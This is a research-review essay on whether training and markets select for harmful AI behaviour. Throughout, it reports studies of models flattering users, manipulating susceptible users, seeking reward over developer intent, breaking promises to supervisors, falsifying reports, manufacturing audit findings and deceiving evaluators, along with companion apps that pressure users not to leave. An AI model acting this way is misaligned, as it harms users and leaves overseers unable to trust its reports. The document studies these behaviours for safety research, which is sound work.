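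The model was tiny by current standards, and one that could do the sums reliably would have had less to gain from hints. The equation has to match the measurements if the sampling is good, so the close match is less impressive than it looks. The more informative result is that rewarding only correct answers produced a model that deferred to mistaken users. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

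### When AI systems design their successors

In these examples, people or training procedures produce the new variants, but Harris models a possible future in which AI systems design their own successors. Each program proposes new programs with certain probabilities. People don't control which designs the programs propose, but they decide how much computing power each program's successors get, and that amount is the program's fitness. The designs form a tree whose branches never rejoin, because there are so many possible programs that the same one is very unlikely to arise twice.

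Fitness doesn't always rise in this model. A program may design a worse successor, which then designs an even worse one, and if every branch does this, people have nothing better to select. In terms of the Price equation, selection raises average fitness, but redesign can lower it by more.

Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply in each generation. This average is a geometric mean, so one bad generation can undo several good ones. A lineage that alternately doubles and halves doesn't grow overall, although the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, and a lineage that grows by a steady 10% per generation will outgrow it. A program may get a lot of computing power at first, but its descendants may still die out because they are poor designers.

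*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) presents a model in which multiplication over generations has a less obvious effect. Copies of an agent choose between two objectives, and all of them face the same conditions at the same time. To take an invented case, suppose people reward accuracy in nine periods out of ten and flattery in the tenth, and discard every copy that does the wrong thing. A lineage in which every copy is always accurate vanishes the first time people reward flattery. If a fraction f of the copies is accurate in each period, long-run growth depends on

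0.9 ln f + 0.1 ln(1 − f)

which is greatest at f = 0.9. Selection then favors a lineage in which a tenth of the copies flatter, even though flattery usually fails. This result depends on everyone changing their standards at once. If different users judged different copies independently, the accurate copies would take over.

Harris proves that average fitness reaches the highest level available if fitness has a ceiling and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy produces only exact copies, which preserves a good design even when its other successors are bad.

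Suppose fitness has a ceiling of 2 and unlocked programs turn at least a tenth of their offspring into locked copies (η = 0.1). The unlocked population then multiplies by at most 1.8 in each generation, while locked copies of a design with a fitness of 1.9 multiply by 1.9. Locked copies of designs close to the best available eventually make up nearly the whole population. Without a ceiling, a new design can be so successful that it far outnumbers all earlier locked copies, even if most of its own successors are failures. Bad programs can then keep reappearing in large numbers.

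A weaker condition gives much less protection. Harris shows that if each program has a chance η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, the long-run average is at least η times the maximum. With the same figures, this guaranteed minimum is only 0.2.

Neither condition describes today's AI industry well. Developers store old models but also retire them, whereas a locked copy has to keep receiving computing power according to its fitness. Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems, the merging of designs, and how the systems respond to what people or other systems do. The theorem is better read as describing a policy that could preserve good designs than as a forecast.

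### Deception and catastrophe in Harris's model

Even when fitness reaches its maximum, people benefit only if fitness reflects what is good for them. Harris considers a program whose fitness is the sum of two independent parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators. Under the same two conditions, selection drives both parts to their highest available levels, because the sum is greatest only when each part is as large as it can be.

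This conclusion depends on the assumptions that deception adds to fitness and is independent of capability. Harris assumes that a program can have any amount of either, and that deceptive programs are neither better nor worse than honest ones at designing capable successors. In practice, evaluators might catch a deceptive program and cut off its computing power. Suppose an honest program receives 10 units of computing power and deception adds 2, but evaluators catch 30% of deceivers and give them nothing. A deceptive program then receives 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 units on average, less than an honest one. With these numbers, deception is a disadvantage once evaluators catch more than one deceiver in six. The theorem therefore applies mainly when evaluators seldom catch deception.

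Rare failures are a separate danger. Harris shows that if a program's average benefit to people varies smoothly with its fitness and stays within fixed limits, the overall benefit settles at the level the fittest programs provide, which may be high or low. This result fails if there is no limit to the harm a program can do, because a disaster caused by a few programs can outweigh the good done by all the others. If one system in a million did ten million times as much harm as an ordinary system did good, the average effect would be harmful. Selection can make such systems steadily rarer without ever making them rare enough for the average effect to be beneficial.

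The assumption of unlimited loss is a reasonable stand-in for a catastrophe that no amount of ordinary benefit could make up for, although no real loss is infinite and Harris also assumes that the effects of different programs simply add up. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) sets a similarly strict standard, under which safety guarantees meant to hold whatever happens must cover every state that the permitted changes can lead to, however improbable.

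### Would objective tests remove the incentive to deceive?

Harris suggests allocating computing power to programs based on their performance on well-defined tasks, not on human judgment. Programs might still score well without doing the task properly, which AI researchers call reward hacking, but they would have no human evaluators to deceive.

The hint experiment shows one limit of this proposal. The reward was fully objective, a correct answer to a sum, yet the models still learned to defer to users who were wrong. They did not learn to deceive an evaluator, so the result is consistent with Harris's narrower claim. But deference can also harm users, and replacing human judges with an answer key did not prevent it.

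Automated scoring is also not always objective, and an automated judge can evidently be deceived just as a person can. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an AI model to investigate other models for bad behavior. They first tried two automated rewards, one for how worrying the findings looked and one based on bad behavior they had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. It became more reliable when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and when some of the investigated models had nothing planted in them.

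It is less clear whether reward hacking leads to wider deception. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent leading models still hack their rewards, and cites research suggesting that this behavior could generalize to deception and sabotage. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes a system more likely to end up pursuing reward itself, because that strategy works in every task. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for a shift toward pursuing reward itself in Olmo 3, an open model trained on answers that a computer could check, and did not find one. One negative result on one model does not rule out the effect, but it suggests that objective rewards need not produce it.

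The proposal fits mathematics and programming best, because a computer can check the result, whereas advice about a divorce has no answer key. If a developer selected only on checkable tasks, the quality of such advice would rise or fall with whatever traits happened to accompany high scores on those tasks. Customers would also still choose products by their own judgment, so seeming useful could help a system sell even after training had stopped rewarding it.

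### A simulation of harmful beliefs that pass tests

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) examines selection by imperfect tests more closely. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a true value, which represents its effect on the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive, without implying any intention to deceive, if its test score is positive and its true value is negative.

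In the simplest version, both numbers follow bell curves centered on zero, with a correlation of ρ between them. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

with the angle in radians. At ρ = 0 the test says nothing about true value, so the four combinations of positive and negative are equally common and 25% of beliefs are deceptive. At ρ = 0.8 the share is about 10%, and at ρ = 1 it is zero.

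Models with higher average test scores leave more copies. At the strongest setting in the main runs, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 4.5 times as likely to be the parent of any given copy. When ρ was 0, the deceptive share ended at about 35% on average, up from the expected 25%, because the test removed beliefs with bad scores and half of those that scored well were harmful. When ρ was 1, no deceptive beliefs remained. Stronger selection changed the population faster but had little effect on its final makeup.

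Eicher next drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs tended to have high scores and high value, neutral ones were slightly positive on both, and deceptive ones had high scores but negative value. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive.

The initial 10% and the final 32% measure different things, so they don't show that deception tripled. The 10% is the share of beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, while the 32% is the share of all beliefs that have a good score and a negative value, including some from the neutral and benign clusters. By that second measure, more than 10% of beliefs were deceptive at the start. The rise from 25% to 35% in the simpler version is better evidence that selection on a poor test increases deception.

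Adding mutation, which replaced some inherited beliefs with random new ones, gave selection more variation to act on. Under strong selection, average test scores were about 0.70 without mutation and 0.96 with it. But among the runs with mutation, true value was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak selection, even though a developer watching only the test scores would have seen steady progress.

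Eicher also tried improving the tests. Making scores reflect true value more closely over time reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points compared with the baseline, but average test scores fell by about 0.10. Eicher treats the lower scores as an economic cost, although customers lose nothing when a test stops rewarding harmful beliefs. Adapting the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when done alone. Combining both improvements with mutation worked best, reducing the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising true value by 0.12, with no clear change in test scores. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three were necessary.

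The simulated models never detect when they are being tested, and their beliefs operate independently of one another, unlike those of a real model. The most important assumption is that a belief's true value affects copying only through its correlation with the test score, so no simulated user abandons a model because it did harm. Eicher's results therefore apply to a market in which everyone chooses models by test score. They cannot show how much deception would survive if the people it harmed could recognize the damage and stop using the model.

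## Does training favor behavior that harms users?

The harmful beliefs in Eicher's simulation existed before selection began. A real chatbot acquires its habits in training, where it can learn to flatter users even though nobody at the company wants it to.

### How training on ratings works

A language model fresh from its first round of training can only continue a piece of text. Developers next train it on good example answers and then use reinforcement learning. In the classic version, people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. If the reward model gives the two answers scores of r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

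1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

Equal scores mean an even chance. If 60% of people prefer the first answer, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The chatbot then writes several answers to each of many prompts, and the training procedure makes those with above-average scores more likely. Chasing scores without limit could push the chatbot into strange text that happens to fool the reward model, so developers usually add a penalty for moving far from its original behavior. If training finds the best balance between score and penalty, the odds of a flattering answer, as against a candid one, become

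old odds × e^(d/β)

where d is the flattering answer's lead in score and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a chatbot flatters in 10% of its answers before training, 60% of raters prefer the flattering version, and the penalty β is 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of flattery, initially 1 to 9, by about 7.6, so the chatbot ends up flattering in about 46% of its answers. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.1), it flatters in 87% of them, even though 40% of raters preferred the candid version.

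*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which people systematically rated agreeable answers above accurate ones that challenged their views. Even without this bias, if raters cannot tell a false compliment from a deserved one, they give both the same score, so d is zero and training leaves the flattery as common as it was.

A trait must also appear in some of the model's answers before training can favor it. Soubki and colleagues showed this in a small artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Unrewarded traits could spread by accompanying good answers, but a trait that no answer had at the start could not spread at all. This limit rarely applies to flattery in chatbots, because the human writing they learn from is full of it. *Select and Improve*, a 2026 study of training for reasoning, found that reinforcement learning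 sometimes raises scores more by choosing among strategies the model picked up earlier than by improving them.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave a brief explanation on April 29, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller one three days later.

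By then, OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. For each update, staff tested many small changes separately and then combined them. The April changes included better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. OpenAI already used other signals for things such as correctness, safety and adherence to the Model Spec, its written guidelines for model behavior.

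Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how two changes, each harmless alone, can do this. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's main score by 1 point and raises its thumbs-up score by 3. If the main score has a weight of 80% and the thumbs-up score 20%, flattery changes the total by −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, so training still discourages it. Now suppose another change halves the main score's penalty for flattery to 0.5. When this change is tested without the thumbs-up score, flattery still lowers the total. With both changes in place, flattery changes the total by −0.4 + 0.6 = +0.2, so training starts to encourage it.

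The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks and did well on standard tests of skills and behavior. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it.

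Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good numbers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was a weak check on this fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then counted thumbs-up ratings in the trial as evidence that the model was good.

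The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* likewise describes the model as endorsing harmful ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

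In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second account, it said it would treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, take testers' impressions more seriously and consider an early trial for volunteers.

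Neither account includes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The case is better evidence that OpenAI's checks could miss harmful behavior. The behavior got through both training and a user trial because the people judging the model liked it. OpenAI removed it only after the release made it conspicuous, so a milder version might have stayed.

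### Simulated users who could be manipulated

Williams and Carroll (2024) had warned of this problem five months earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings based on practical uses of chatbots. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception that earned good feedback.

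In some experiments, only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate these users while treating everyone else properly.

Training can favor manipulating susceptible users even when they are a small group. Suppose they make up 2% of users, and 60% of users, susceptible or not, approve of an honest answer. A manipulative answer wins approval from 90% of susceptible users but only 20% of the rest. If a chatbot manipulated everyone, its approval would fall from 60% to about 21%, and training would quickly eliminate that behavior. If it manipulated only the susceptible users, its approval would rise to 60.6%. That gain is small, but training compares answers to similar prompts, and in conversations with susceptible users the manipulative answer usually wins.

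Such targeting is also hard to catch. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Monitoring the overall approval rate wouldn't help either, since it would rise slightly.

Williams and Carroll tried two remedies: continued safety training and a second model that filtered out bad answers during training. These helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler.

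The experimenters simulated the susceptible users, so they partly chose how readily those users rewarded manipulation. The GPT-4o update has since shown that feedback from real users can contribute to harmful behavior in a widely used product. But OpenAI did not report that the model singled out susceptible people, so that part of the 2024 result has weaker support from real use.

More recent experiments often use automated scoring. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, such as a flawed measure of success or a chance for the model to grade itself. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

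### Do models learn to please the grader?

A model may learn a separate trick for each loophole, or it may learn more generally to work out what earns a good score and do that. AI researchers call the general tendency reward-seeking. Ordinary tests can't easily reveal it. When the grader (the process that scores the answers) rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeker gives the same answers as a model that shares the developer's aims. Both earn the same scores, so training can't favor one over the other.

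*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving models false beliefs. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents.

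The documents for one copy described a grader that preferred one style of computer code and users who preferred another. The documents for a second copy swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences. If each copy wrote in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

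The documents described only what people or graders wanted, not how an AI system behaved, so they gave the models no example to imitate. The comparison needed two opposed preferences because, in early trials, a model that learned only about the grader's preference sometimes assumed that users shared it. That model could then follow the grader while trying to serve the users.

Højmark and colleagues repeated this for three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. That required 36 retrained copies of each saved version. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions favored the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever party it was paired with. Results for pairs without the grader changed little, which makes it less likely that later versions had merely become better at learning from documents. The increase was clear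 on short programming problems but uncertain on some longer ones.

Coding style harms nobody, so the researchers also tested honesty. They had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then gave it a task it could finish only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
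|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents. Documents saying that the grader wanted the task finished therefore changed little, but documents saying that the grader wanted honesty made the model mostly honest. Its honesty depended heavily on what it believed would earn a good score. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

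Højmark and colleagues then examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one measure of coding style, this training raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

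To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but for a model trained to please users, it pointed slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers suspect that this model had not learned to please users well. They also had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a finding of no reward-seeking in a new model would be hard to interpret.

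The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, and OpenAI's customers never used these versions. Højmark and colleagues cite two findings that suggest similar behavior elsewhere. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was taking a grader into account in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In June 2026, the evaluation group METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

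None of these tests directly measured harm to users. A reward-seeking chatbot would tend to flatter users if it expected their ratings to determine its score, and would tend to be accurate if it expected a careful fact-checker to score it. Its behavior would be least predictable where it thought nobody was checking.

### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Developers often respond to a model's bad habit by training on a wider range of tasks, so that training no longer rewards tricks that work on only one kind of task. This may help bad habits that work across many tasks to spread.

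Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring training pressures. Apollo Research published it in December 2026 with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Researchers can use the framework to test quantitatively the arguments they had mostly made in words. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

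A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose developers train a model for 1,000 steps. For each task, a habit that works only on that task starts out 100 times as common as the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. The two earn equal rewards, and every step in which a strategy succeeds multiplies its weight by 1.01.

If there is only one task, both strategies grow by the same factor, and the special habit stays 100 times as common as the general strategy. If there are ten tasks, each special habit grows during only 100 of the steps, while the general strategy grows during all 1,000. The general strategy gains on each special habit by a factor of 1.01^900, or about 7,700, and ends up 77 times as common as each one. With two tasks, it would narrowly overtake them.

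In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it is extremely rare at the start, but the rarer it is at the start, the more varied the tasks have to be for this to happen.

These calculations depend on what a model learns in one task carrying over to others. If learning to please a grader in programming didn't affect a model's behavior in medicine, reward-seeking would have no advantage over a habit specific to one task. The negative result on Olmo 3 is a reason for caution.

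Varied training tasks also help every other strategy that works across tasks, including sincerely trying to do what the developer wants. Reward-seeking outscores sincerity only where the grader makes mistakes, because a sincere model then loses points that a reward-seeker collects. If graders rewarded the wrong answer in 2% of cases, the two strategies would score differently only in those cases. Adding carelessly scored tasks could therefore increase the advantage of reward-seeking, while adding accurately scored tasks would favor neither strategy.

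A model might also learn some related aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that selection could favor, with no special reason to expect it over the others. For example, a model could care about the score for a whole task or about how strongly training reinforces a single action. These motives would look alike during most of training but might lead to different behavior afterwards.

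### Can training for good behavior carry over too?

The argument that general habits spread also applies to good habits. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older versions of the company's Claude models. They trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. When the model itself faced fictional dilemmas in a test, its rate of misbehavior fell to nearly zero, even though giving advice is quite different from resisting temptation. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should act and why also helped.

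Training on cases that closely resembled the test was less useful because it improved the test scores but not the model's behavior in separate audits. A model can pass such cases by learning a narrow rule for them, and the training does not require anything broader.

OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning that rewards beneficial traits in one field, such as health, improves a model's behavior in others. It rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios and found broad improvements on several tests of alignment, according to *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026). OpenAI had not released its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own and repeated the core experiment on a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B. The model improved in fields the training had not covered and became harder to corrupt with prompts that told it to play a bad character. But two newer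 models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect their data was not good enough for these models, which also had less room to improve.

Mohsin and colleagues target sycophancy directly. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, which doesn't distinguish between faults such as giving up a correct position under social pressure and ignoring the evidence in the prompt. The researchers replaced this score with five parts: resisting pressure, following the evidence, changing position when the evidence points the other way, not agreeing by default, and being correct on questions of fact.

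The training set had 800 groups of examples. Each group had one question, two passages of evidence that supported opposite answers, and statements from supposed authorities that applied three levels of pressure. To score well, a model had to change its answer when the evidence changed and keep it when only the pressure changed.

On an outside test after training, five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were each about 16 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer the user had suggested. Llama 3.1's rate, for example, fell from 71.5% to 55%. This is a real improvement, especially because the training had not included that kind of pressure, but Llama 3.1 still accepted the wrong answer more than half the time. The training did not make the models less likely to accept a user's misleading premise or moral framing.

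An early version of the training set no minimum length for answers, and the model began to give very short, noncommittal replies. These avoided giving in to the user but weren't very useful. The researchers had to change the procedure so that it didn't reward evasion.

The results may be uneven partly because sycophancy is more than one habit. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted a model in 948 situations to agree with people out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A program that read only the answers classified them correctly 57.8% of the time, but the three kinds were perfectly distinguishable in the model's internal activity from the middle layers onward. A reward based on answers alone might therefore suppress one kind and leave another in place. The three kinds came from the researchers' instructions, so they may not match how sycophancy arises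 in ordinary use, although a smaller test without those instructions gave similar results.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, wrote in an update on the team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is an insider's judgment, not the result of one experiment, but it comes from a company that has published some of the best evidence that such training can carry over to other contexts.

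Lindsey's view is compatible with the successes. Kutasov and colleagues also found that one kind of training carried over while another improved little besides the test scores. Reward-seeking could partly explain this, since a model that pursues good scores may treat alignment training as information about what the grader rewards in a particular setting. Højmark and colleagues mention early evidence for this from an experiment in which training against deception carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

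### Selection within a training run and between releases

Training selects among answers, while a company or its customers select among finished models. Selection in training is much faster. Samyani and Jozdien's modest experiment scored 51,200 answers over 100 training steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step. By comparison, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

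Training and selection among finished models can favor different behavior. A transposable element can multiply within an animal's DNA while making the animal less likely to reproduce. Similarly, flattery can become more common during a training run even if it makes the finished model less likely to reach the public or stay in use. For example, flattery did well in training for the GPT-4o update but then led OpenAI to withdraw it.

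Selection and training also treat failure differently. If people usually reward accuracy but occasionally reward flattery, the all-or-nothing selection in *Alignment by Socialization* favors a lineage in which a few copies flatter. Training that maximizes average reward will push the model to be accurate every time, because an occasional low score barely lowers the average.

Companies and customers can choose only among the models that training has produced. If five candidate versions all learned from the same ratings and each flatters users in 40% to 50% of its answers, even a perfect judge cannot pick one that flatters in fewer than 40%. To get below that, developers have to change the training, for example by using separate rewards, as Mohsin and colleagues did.

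Deployment also affects training, because users' ratings of a released model help train its successor. If flattery drives away the users who dislike it, those who remain will tend to rate it highly, and the next round of ratings will favor it more strongly. Some users grow attached to a flattering model, and many protested when OpenAI later retired GPT-4o.

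## Do users and customers leave AI systems that harm them?

Those protesters wanted to keep a model that OpenAI had once had to fix because it flattered people too much. Their campaign gives some reason to doubt the second premise of the argument that harmful systems disappear on their own, that users are less likely to keep a system that harms them. Harm drives users away only if they notice it, connect it to the product and expect to be better off without the product. Some kinds of harm meet these conditions far more often than others.

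### Harms that users notice and harms they miss

When AI-written code crashes, the programmer usually finds out within minutes. Mistakes in a restaurant order are just as obvious. McDonald's tested an automated order-taker from IBM at more than 100 American drive-throughs, and customers posted videos of it adding food they had not asked for. McDonald's ended the test in 2024 but did not give up on the technology, saying it still expected voice ordering to be part of its future.

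Visible mistakes do not always cost a company much revenue. In April 2025, a support chatbot for the AI programming tool Cursor invented a rule that limited each subscription to one device. Some programmers said they were canceling, and the company apologized. By June, its annualized revenue had passed $500 million.

Even experts can misjudge what a tool does for them. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Most kept using the main tool after the experiment. Coding tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about today's products, but these programmers could see every line of code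 and still did not notice they were losing time.

Students can similarly misjudge how much they have learned. Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gave some high-school students in Turkey a chatbot that gave direct answers to their mathematics questions. These students did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam without the chatbot. They did not think they had learned less. A second chatbot, which gave hints that teachers had helped to write, largely avoided the loss.

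Other research broadly agrees, although little of it is strong. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (November 2026) reports that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

The review did not examine which tools students keep using. But a student with homework due tomorrow has a reason to prefer a tool that does it for them. The harm to their learning shows up weeks later in an exam, where a bad mark could have many causes.

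### Do people return to a chatbot that flatters them?

Flattery is even harder to recognize as harm because it is pleasant. Until recently, researchers mostly measured it without asking the people being flattered. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none captured how people perceive it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known experiments since then, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The forum's readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models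 took the writer's side 51% of the time.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that took their side or one that did not. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

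Nobody knows who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to side with themselves. The other two experiments avoid this problem by using imagined conflicts based on Reddit posts whose writers had been in the wrong. Their results were in the same direction. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

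The evidence that people prefer flattery is weaker than it looks, because the experiment compared a flattering chatbot with a harsh one. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report instructing one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Many people would rather return to an adviser who approves of them than to one who condemns them, but they might still prefer a balanced opinion to flattery. The experiment also recorded only what people said they would do, not whether they came back.

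In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabeled chatbots in random order: one that affirmed the user's views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Each person then picked the chatbot they would most like to continue with. The affirming chatbot was chosen 54.6% of the time, well above the one-third expected by chance.

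People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company with a single chatbot would therefore gain from flattery in a market like this one. But more than 45% of people chose one of the other two, so a rival that flatters less could still find plenty of customers.

To look for harm over a longer period, the same team assigned 1,364 American adults to one of the three kinds of chatbot or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot. They spent no less time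 with other people, and their mood was no worse.

This harm is small, and a user would have trouble noticing it, let alone blaming the chatbot for it. About as many people dropped out with the flattering chatbot as with the others. This is weak evidence of whether they would have stayed by choice, because the researchers paid participants and gave a $10 bonus to those who completed every session.

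*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that they could weaken users' control over their own beliefs or decisions. In high-risk subjects, conversations with these signs made up a larger share in months when the subject was more popular. The study could not determine whether users preferred such conversations or something else changed at the same time.

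### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Companies that sell AI companions have a direct interest in keeping people talking, since many earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six companion apps do when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations with each app, an AI model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye.

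Five of the apps answered with emotional pressure in 37% of cases overall, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, never did, and it belongs to a company with a legal duty to consider the public benefit. So companion apps can be built without this behavior, and users who dislike it have an alternative.

The researchers next tested whether the pressure works on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion replied with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages modeled on those from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, imagined it came from an app they used, and rated how likely they would be to quit that app.

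| Companion's reply to a goodbye | Messages the user sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 0.9 | 70 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 1.0 | 48 |
| Demands an answer first | 1.5 | 60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 74 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 43 |

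All five tactics kept people talking longer. Begging, demanding and grabbing also made people more inclined to quit. The hint about one more thing kept people talking the longest, an average of 98 seconds compared with 16 for the neutral farewell. It did not measurably increase their intention to quit, and the slightly lower figure in the table could easily be due to chance.

People who got the hint stayed because they were curious and did not report enjoying it more. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, as if afraid of hurting the companion's feelings.

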